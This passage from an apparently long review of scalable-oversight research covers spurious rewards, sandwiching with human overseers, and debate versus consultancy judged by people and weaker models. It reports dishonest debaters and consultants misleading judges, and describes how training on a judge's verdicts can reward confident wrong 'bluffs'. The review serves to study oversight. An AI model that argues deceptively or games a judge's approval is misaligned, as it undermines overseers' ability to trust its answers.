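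They also trained a detector to find shared mistakes among the claims both models accepted. It ranked a shared mistake above a correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar datasets and about 65% of the time on new ones; guessing would score 50%. The detector needs correct labels for training, so it is less reliable on datasets that lack them, where researchers would most want to use it.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

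None of these comparisons shows how much a student would have improved without any useful signal. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example from reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to each math problem, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Normally a program rewards the correct answers, but the researchers used other rewards instead, including one decided by a virtual coin toss. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, from a starting accuracy of 49.4%.

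| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The 21.4-point gain from the coin toss must have come from what the model already had. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, even though it could not run the code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without training.

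They suggest that the training algorithm favored this habit by accident. The algorithm clips large changes in the probability of each word, and they calculate that this slightly favors whatever the model was already likely to write. When they removed the clipping, the gain was no longer reliable, though some runs still improved by chance.

The same rewards mostly failed on other model families, with Llama and OLMo models improving little or getting worse. The 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, had questions newer than the Qwen model's training data. On those questions, even the Qwen model gained at most 4.5 points from the weaker rewards, and correct rewards clearly worked better.

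In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that Qwen had memorized MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate dropped to zero. When they trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that training on spurious rewards activates memorized answers.

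The low starting score may have exaggerated the gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much higher before training when they left out the standard chat format, and that much of the apparent gain only brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone claiming reinforcement learning improved a model's reasoning should at least show that it beats prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

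Memorization cannot be the whole explanation, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, using OLMo-2, one of the families where Shao and colleagues had seen little effect. They compared a version from the end of pretraining with one that had a little further training on more selective data. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7.

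Results varied widely between runs. The later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but picking out that run requires the correct answers, so the average over all runs is the fairer measure.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the cause as still open and cites one study that found the clipping effect too small to explain the gains. Whether the model drew on memorized answers, a habit of writing code or a real skill makes little difference to a control experiment, because none of them came from the reward, but it matters a great deal to whether the gain will carry over to new questions.

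### Labels the student makes for itself

Researchers can also use labels that the student generates itself instead of random ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. The method starts by randomly labeling about eight examples. It then adds or revises one label at a time, choosing the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given all the others. It also repairs contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both being marked correct. It mostly keeps changes that improve a score, which rewards labels that predict one another well and penalizes contradictions.

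The next table compares Llama models trained on these labels with the same models trained on labels from outside.

| Task | Outside labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | Human judgments | 65.5% | 68.0% |
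| Guessing a blogger's gender | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

People were right only 60% of the time on the last task, so they would have been weak overseers for it, but their oversight was unnecessary.

Wen and colleagues also made labels that were as accurate as the model's own but had random errors, and put both kinds into long prompts as examples. The random errors did more harm, whereas Burns and colleagues found that random errors did less harm than easily copied ones. A prompt holds few examples, only 160 for the task of comparing responses, so random errors have less chance to average out. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's own labels also fit its understanding of the task better. Whether an error pattern does harm can therefore depend on the method and the number of labels.

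The approach still uses some outside information, because the prompt describes the task and the researchers supply the rule about contradictions. It fails when this information is not enough. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. The model did no better than chance because it could recognize the word "sun" but had no way to know that the word mattered. A few labels from an overseer who knew the rule could have provided that information.

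Wen and colleagues also used the method on a larger scale, to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one whose reward model had learned from Anthropic's human labels, though it did worse on math and coding. This lends some support to the suspicion in Anthropic's later automated study that a one-token question failed to elicit what Sonnet 4 knew about good responses.

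### Subtracting the control

If training on an overseer's labels raises a student's score by 21 points, and training on random labels or rewards raises it by the same amount, the experiment gives no evidence that the student learned anything from the overseer. In the Qwen experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4, so only the difference of 7.7 points is evidence of what the correct answers contributed.

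Labels may contain information about the task even when the control produces an equal gain. If a student already knew the task and needed only some training to show it, even perfect labels would add nothing. The labels might also have produced the same improvement in a different way. To find out what they contain, researchers need a task on which the control fails, such as the poems about the sun. If a student scores 50% on that task without an overseer and 90% with one, the overseer's labels must have supplied something the student needed, though this may only have been which of many familiar ideas to apply.

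## Experiments with human overseers

Researchers cannot test copies of one person under different conditions, as they can when they train copies of a student model on different labels. Experiments with human overseers therefore compare different people, or the same people before and after they get help, and usually involve few participants. When the overseers fall short, the cause may be the information they could see, what they could work out from it, or how the researchers asked them.

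### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment based on Cotra's sandwiching proposal. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU and from QuALITY, a reading test about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five, while the assistant had the whole text.

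Ten people took part, five for each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best performer in each group (who scored 84% and 89% without help), because sandwiching needs people who lack something the model can supply.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no help | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
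| Assistant alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assistant's help closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. The rest of the gap is hard to interpret because the expert scores come from other settings. The MMLU expert score of 90% is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would score, and the QuALITY expert score of 93.5% comes from readers with no time limit.

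On QuALITY, part of the remaining gap was a method limit. Combining four people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy by 9.2 points, more than half of the distance to the experts. Nobody had to see more of the story, because the four readers made different mistakes and these partly canceled out. (For an experimenter who had only one reader, the other three would count as extra information.)

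On MMLU, the combined vote was only 2.6 points better than one person. Participants could not look anything up, so several of them could accept the same false claim from the assistant. About 16 of the 22 wrong answers in the combined vote carried the highest possible confidence, so filtering by confidence would have caught few of them. The main problem was probably that participants had little to judge by except the assistant's claims. The assistant may also have lacked the information to answer some questions, but nobody tested this by fine-tuning it on correct answers.

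### Knowing when to defer

The gain on MMLU may not have required much oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, for a total score of 57%. If this person accepts the assistant's direct answer instead of guessing, and the assistant is right on 57% of those questions too, the score becomes

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

which is what the participants achieved. They would only have needed to recognize what they already knew. The estimate is generous, since the assistant would probably do worse than usual on questions that people find hard.

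*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this strategy in Bowman and colleagues' data. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. A repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern, but the QuALITY data did not. The pattern makes it less likely that cross-examination produced most of the gain, but it does not prove that questioning the assistant was useless, because hard questions may lead to longer conversations.

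Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that people would know little about. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could chat with GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was correct on exactly three of each person's four questions, so anyone who always accepted it would have scored 75%. Participants scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after.

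Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, but they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. With no outside sources, they would have had little chance of finding the right answer if the model's mistakes had been consistent.

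Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This group scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests showed no significant benefit. The group that read the arguments did better when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

In a second experiment, people could check the facts. For each of 48 similar questions, 106 freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, again correct 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of research questions from GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%.

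For each question that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists had judged that the list contained at least one suggestion likely to lead a non-expert toward the correct answer. People could therefore probably have found the evidence they needed, but after their research they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. On this account, people saw enough evidence but drew the wrong conclusions from it, and seeing GPT-4's answer first may have contributed.

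Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores were far more spread out. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. If the groups did not really differ, the best two of all 116 people would both fall in a group of ten less than 1% of the time. Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to this group at random, so these results are only a hint that GPT-4's answer may have pulled everyone toward 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones.

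### Short and long debates about a story

Debate is meant to prevent this kind of deference by giving the judge a case for each side. The first tests of debate on QuALITY were disappointing. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges limited time with a story, plus one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, and neither did a second round of counterarguments in a follow-up study. A year later, judges in Michael and colleagues' debates about QuALITY stories were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancies. Many things had changed between the two projects:

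| | Parrish and colleagues | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One or two rounds | As many rounds as the judge wanted, at a small cost |
| Debaters | People hired to write arguments | Experienced competitive debaters |
| Judge's access to the story | Limited reading time | Only the quotations that debaters revealed |
| Judge's role | Reads finished arguments | Asks questions during the debate |
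| Comparison | Judges with no arguments | Consultancy |

Any of the first four changes could have made debate work better. For example, a judge who can ask questions can request the relevant passage. Michael and colleagues also compared human debaters with AI ones, and found some evidence that greater skill improves debate and makes consultancy worse.

The two results are compatible because the studies compared debate with different things. Michael and colleagues compared it with a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half of the time, while Parrish and colleagues compared it with a few minutes with the story. Debate could beat the single expert and still be no better than those few minutes. Together, the studies are therefore weak evidence that the early failure was a method limit, and we can't tell from them which change mattered.

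Each study contains better evidence. Parrish and colleagues found that short extracts chosen by people who knew the story improved judges' accuracy. The judges could therefore have done better with the same reading time, but the written arguments didn't give them what they needed. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the judges' errors in human debates to mistakes by the honest debater. A better debater might have avoided those mistakes, so even with judges at 84% accuracy, some of the shortfall was probably a method limit.

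### Debates about unfamiliar facts

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured what judges believed both before and after a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerns supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned it, and the false one is that the government funded exploratory research and decided the idea was not viable.

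Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words each time. Across five experiments, 507 people judged a debate or a consultancy. Roughly half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, the accuracy of 80 people fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The final accuracies differ by less than nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The changes in accuracy differ by more, partly because the debate group happened to start lower.

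The direction in which people changed their minds is stronger evidence. Debate corrected 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong and misled only 4 of the 38 who started out right. Consultancy corrected 16 of 39 and misled 18 of 41, as one would expect if many people simply believed a consultant who was right half the time.

In two other experiments, people read a debate and answered before discussing it with others. Reading the debate raised their accuracy by less, 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all 324 people who read a debate and then answered its question, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so ten points is a better estimate of the benefit than sixteen.

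Discussing the debate with other people made judges more confident but barely changed their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Voting worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges of the same debate in threes, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. More confident judges were more likely to be right, unlike in Bowman and colleagues' MMLU experiment. In one sample, 61.3% of all judges were right after the debate, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85, who made up only 28% of the sample.

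Much of the remaining error probably came from the judges' lack of evidence. The debaters had no source text to quote, and the judges were not allowed to look anything up. One debater could point out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other could insist that no such aircraft had ever worked reliably. The judge had to decide which claim sounded more plausible. Judges who started with the false general belief were right only 44% of the time after the debate. An experiment that let judges check a few claims could show how much of the error came from missing evidence.

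### Judges who start near the top

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges and concluded that debate has doubtful benefits for them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. These judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a difference between their results and those of human judges could reflect either the kind of judge or how much room each had to improve. Counting how many wrong answers each judge corrected, and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones, helps to separate these explanations.

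| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
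| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |

By this measure, GPT-5.2 was a better judge than the people were. Even Sonnet 4 lost right answers at about the same rate as people did, but it had many more of them to lose. If people had started at 85.3% and changed their minds at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have been

0.853 + 0.147 × 0.35 − 0.853 × 0.105 ≈ 0.81

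so debate would have appeared to harm them too. In practice the rates would probably change, because someone who knows an answer is harder to talk out of it than someone who guessed, and the human rate of lost answers rests on only four people. Still, the starting scores alone could account for much of the difference between people and Sonnet 4.

Carro and colleagues tried to even out the starting scores by instructing half of the AI judges to hold the false general belief. Average accuracy before the debate then fell to between 50% and 54%. With this much room to improve, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points and GPT-4o gained 7, much like the human judges, while the other three models hardly changed. This comparison is also imperfect, because a model playing a mistaken person still has the correct facts, and its verdict may depend on how strictly it stays in character.

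Three small open models became less accurate after a debate. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 62.8%. It was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 42.4% of the time when that argument came second.

### Asking people easier questions

People can also fail as overseers because they cannot put what they want into words. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in website design. A non-expert starts with a one-sentence request, such as a site for sharing recipes, and a model has to write a detailed requirements document. The final score is the proportion of the user's actual requirements that the document meets.

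Zhou and colleagues' method divides the project into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the system asks the user to choose between options or rank them, though the user may also reply "don't care" or "don't know". It records these preferences and uses them to revise the remaining questions. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary open-ended conversation and with coding tools that wrote the document directly from the request. The experiment follows the sandwiching design, but another language model played the non-expert in the 37 main test cases, and an AI grader replaced the experts.

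| Model that wrote the document | No conversation | Open-ended conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The simulated user had the full list of requirements in every conversation. For all three models, open-ended conversation therefore failed to draw out information that the user had, which is a method limit. Some of the improvement may come from the number of questions rather than their form. Scores rose as the user answered more questions, and Zhou and colleagues do not report that the two kinds of conversation had the same number.

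There is little evidence from real users. Zhou and colleagues hired one non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5, and the scores again rose with the number of questions. In a separate check, the simulated user gave the same answer as people 68% of the time, while people agreed with one another 72% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask the questions. When they rewarded it only for getting fewer "don't care" replies, the average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. When they added rewards from a grader that could see the user's full requirements, the score reached 0.559. Because the grader supplied information that the user's replies did not contain, the higher score does not show that the first training method failed to make full use of those replies.

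## Debates judged by weaker language models

Researchers can run far more debates with language models as judges than with people, and can show the same debate to different judges. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls for their 2024 study. These experiments show that the value of a debate depends on what the judge can already see.

### Delivering a text the judge cannot read

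Khan and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debate questions about QuALITY stories for three rounds. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed which quotations were genuine. The table shows how often a language model chose the correct answer from two options.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% |
| Consultancy | 54% |
| Debate | 76% |
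| Full story | 92.5% |

Without help the judge was guessing (first row), and with the whole story it was right nine times out of ten (last row). The difference is the most a debate could add, and debate achieved about 60% of it.

The judge's accuracy depended mostly on the quotations. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Arguments gave the dishonest debater more room to mislead. Khan and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater who did not have to provide genuine quotations could invent a different story.

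Part of the remaining gap was a method limit. Having the judge assess each debate several times and taking the majority verdict removed 19% of the errors, so a single reading missed information that the transcripts contained. The debaters also chose poor evidence. When people judged, 67% of the wrong verdicts after debates involved quotations that the honest debater had chosen badly. Longer debates did not solve this, since model judges did best after one or two rounds.

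### Helping a judge who already has the evidence

In a visible-evidence task, a judge answering alone already has full access to the evidence, so the judge-alone and full-access baselines are the same. Debate can beat that score only by improving the judge's reasoning. The debaters' own accuracy roughly indicates how much improvement is possible.

Kenton and colleagues tested nine tasks with 128 questions each, using Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters. Three tasks hid an article from the judge. Five, which included math and logic questions, gave the judge the whole problem as text, and one used images. The table compares debate with the same judge answering alone, without the article in the three tasks that had one.

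| Judge | Hidden article | Whole problem visible (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Even on the hidden-article tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article. On the visible text tasks, only GPT-3.5 clearly gained from debate, and its p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence given that there were four judges. On the image task, debate made no clear difference. Carro and colleagues' AI judges, which also had no hidden text to learn about, had similarly mixed results.

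Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges made poor use of the debates because training prepares models to answer questions rather than weigh arguments. That would be a method limit. An experiment in the online post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* supports this idea, using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two weak models learned to judge from 500 GPT-4o debates and the correct answers, while control copies learned from the same questions and answers without the debates.

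On 1,000 test questions, GPT-3.5 scored 73.2% with debates versus 69.2% for its control, and GPT-4o mini scored 79.3% versus 73.0%. Access to correct answers cannot explain these gains, because the controls had it too. Without the training, GPT-3.5 did not score higher than the control, regardless of which debaters it judged.

Training the judge cannot help much if the debaters have nothing to add. The trained GPT-3.5 judge gained only about half a point when GPT-3.5 also played the debaters. However, GPT-4o mini gained almost five points from debates between copies of itself, so a debater doesn't always have to be stronger than the judge.

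Some apparent failures came from the questions, not the judge. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited the ambiguity. Only one of the 12 was impossible to decide without outside information.

Elasky and colleagues had a worse version of this problem with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. In one task, a program must list the dates in a range, including both endpoints. January 1 to January 10 should therefore give ten dates, but the official test accepts only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved them, and its verdicts were scored as wrong. In early experiments, debate seemed to make judges approve 90% of faulty programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this to faults in the benchmark,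 and an automated review found problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks.

### When the consultant has to defend a wrong answer

Debate beat consultancy much more consistently than it beat a judge answering alone. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy was probably a weak baseline because the consultant was assigned the correct answer only half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%, however much the consultant knows.

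A judge who always believes the consultant scores higher when the consultant may choose which answer to argue for. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 84% of the visible text questions, so this judge would score 84%. The 34-point difference comes entirely from the consultant's choice of answers, because the judge behaves the same way in both cases.

Kenton and colleagues also tested this fairer version, called open consultancy. They compared it with open debate, in which one debater chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it. On hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy. On the visible tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and weaker judges did better in open consultancy.

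An important advantage of open debate was that judges were much more likely to notice when the strong model chose a wrong answer. They also rejected more of its right answers, which lowered overall accuracy because right answers were far more common. When most answers are right, a judge who approves everything can have high accuracy while giving a training method no way to tell good answers from bad ones.

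### A proposer and a critic

The 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues avoids both problems by using open consultancy as the baseline and a score that does not reward blanket approval. In its version of debate, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree. The two then defend their views over two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

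The judge can see the whole problem and the solution. The tasks are 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program has to pass hidden tests, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid.

The score is macro-F1. For the class of wrong solutions, F1 is

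F1 = 2c / (2c + f + m)

where c is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, f is the number of correct solutions it rejects, and m is the number of wrong solutions it approves. The researchers calculate F1 for correct solutions in the same way, with approval and rejection swapped, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that approves 50 of the correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones also has an accuracy of 70%, but its macro-F1 is 0.67.

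The next table shows how much debate raised macro-F1 over open consultancy, in points out of 100.

| Debater → judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
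| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped three of the five pairings. It made no clear difference to the other two, where the data rule out a gain of more than about four points. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judging prompt, and Elasky and colleagues consider this figure more reliable.

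Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions. The share of problems on which a judge approved a wrong solution fell from 16.0% to 8.7% for Qwen, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. Judges did not reject correct solutions more often.

On the puzzles, showing Opus 4.5 the proposer's defense along with its solution, rather than the solution alone, cut false rejections from 21.0% of puzzles to 2.5% but raised false approvals from 16.0% to 27.7%. An explanation makes a rule more convincing whether the rule is right or wrong. The critic gave the judge specific reasons for doubt.

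### What the critic knows and what the judge checks

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. The next table gives the evidence for both conditions. Its "checked" columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking themselves, such as tracing the program on an example.

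| Debater → judge | Critic's errors | Judge's errors, seeing only the solution | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 11% | 22% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 24% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.5 | 22% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 20% | 17% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 24% | 25% | 67% | 53% |

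In the three successful pairings, the critic made far fewer mistakes than the judge working alone. In the other two, it did about as well as the judge or slightly worse. All five debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage did not predict where debate would help.

In one programming problem, a critic's advantage over the judge helped the judge reach the right verdict. The program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below 3. Without a critic, the Qwen judge reran the examples from the problem and approved the program when they passed. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge wrote its own test, found the mistake and rejected the program.

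The gpt-oss judge dismissed a similar piece of information. A program should have printed 1 for the input 0, but it printed 4. The critic pointed to this input but misstated the output. The judge incorrectly replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and approved it with 99% confidence. Tracing the short program once on this input would have shown the mistake.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, build a protocol in which a model's argument counts as evidence only if it passes checks that the overseer carries out. One of their examples is a conference schedule that has to meet many requirements. If 1 requirement in 100 is violated, checking one at random finds the problem only 1% of the time. If a critic names the violated requirement, the overseer still has to check it, but that one check is enough.

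If the critic knows nothing that the judge does not, the debate gives the judge no new information, and reading the transcript more carefully would not help. This is an information limit for that pair of models. If the critic has found a real mistake and the judge could confirm it but doesn't, this is a method limit. The gpt-oss judge was evidently able to check solutions, since it did so for 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy.

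Both conditions failed in both unsuccessful pairings, so the study cannot show which failure was responsible. Similar error rates do not prove that the critic had nothing to add, because it and the judge may be wrong about different solutions. If the gpt-oss critic and judge made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on only about 3% of problems, and a judge that could tell which of them was right would do very well. They probably share many mistakes, but the input of 0 shows that the critic sometimes had information the judge lacked.

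Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. A factor unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two, and there are many factors to choose from. General capability is also hard to rule out as an explanation, because the successful pairings used the most capable models. The tasks differed too, with two of the three successes on puzzles and both failures on code. A single AI reviewer produced the checking rates, and no human checked its ratings.

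### Giving the same debates to a better judge

Changing the judge while keeping the same transcripts can help separate the explanations. Elasky and colleagues did this for the larger Qwen pairing, replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model that had played the debaters. They also tried a simpler judging prompt. The table gives macro-F1. "One critique" means the judge saw the solution and the critic's opening, but no later speeches.

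| Judge and prompt | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that lowered the consultancy baseline. It told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and work through its own test, and the 35B judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs. A simpler prompt raised this judge's consultancy score by 8 points and its debate score by 1. The gpt-oss judge, however, did worse without the original prompt. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain from debate was only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

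The stronger judge was much better at assessing solutions alone, but the debate scores barely changed. In all three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic. This suggests that the critic's ability limited the result for the larger Qwen pairing, and that a better critic would help more than a better judge. The evidence is incomplete because the stronger judge was the same model as the critic and probably had the same blind spots. A judge from another model family might have corrected some of the critic's mistakes.

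The same experiment would be more informative for the pairings where debate failed. If a more careful judge did better with the old transcripts than with the solutions alone, the critics must have supplied useful information that the original judge failed to use. Elasky and colleagues tried a newer judge of similar size on the smaller Qwen pairing, but the judge got stuck repeating itself so often that they did not report its scores.

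### One critique is enough

The table also shows that the rebuttals added nothing for the larger Qwen pairing. On 94% to 99% of problems in the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate. On the programming problems, one critique and a verdict cost about 2 cents, and the full debate cost 6 cents. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant benefit from using three rounds instead of one.

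The critic helped by checking the solution independently, and adding more text from the proposer's side did not have the same effect. When two consultants independently wrote and defended solutions, macro-F1 rose by only 2.1 points over ordinary consultancy for the larger Qwen pairing, which could be chance, and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller pairing.

This result is narrower than what debate theory predicts, since the theory assumes that debaters answer each other until they reach a question the judge can settle. None of the debaters in these comparisons had been trained to win debates against each other, and their rebuttals mostly repeated or defended what the judge had already seen. Such training could make the rebuttals more useful.

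## Training models through debate

When a judge's verdicts are used as the training reward, the student also learns to produce the wrong answers that the judge tends to accept. The verdicts can then carry less and less information about which answers are right, even if the judge does not change.

### How a fixed judge becomes less informative

Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct solutions to math problems, 20% of ordinary wrong solutions, and 95% of bluffs, which are wrong solutions written in confident language. At first only 5% of wrong solutions are bluffs, so the judge approves about 24% of wrong solutions overall. Early in training, the student produces fewer ordinary wrong solutions and more correct solutions and bluffs, so accuracy rises. Eventually nearly all the remaining wrong solutions are bluffs. The judge approves bluffs slightly more often than correct solutions, so further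 training slowly makes the student less accurate.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze reinforcement learning with unreliable yes/no rewards. They summarize the judge with a single number:

J = share of correct answers approved − share of wrong answers approved

In their simplest model, the proportion of wrong answers, p, changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² (1 − p)²

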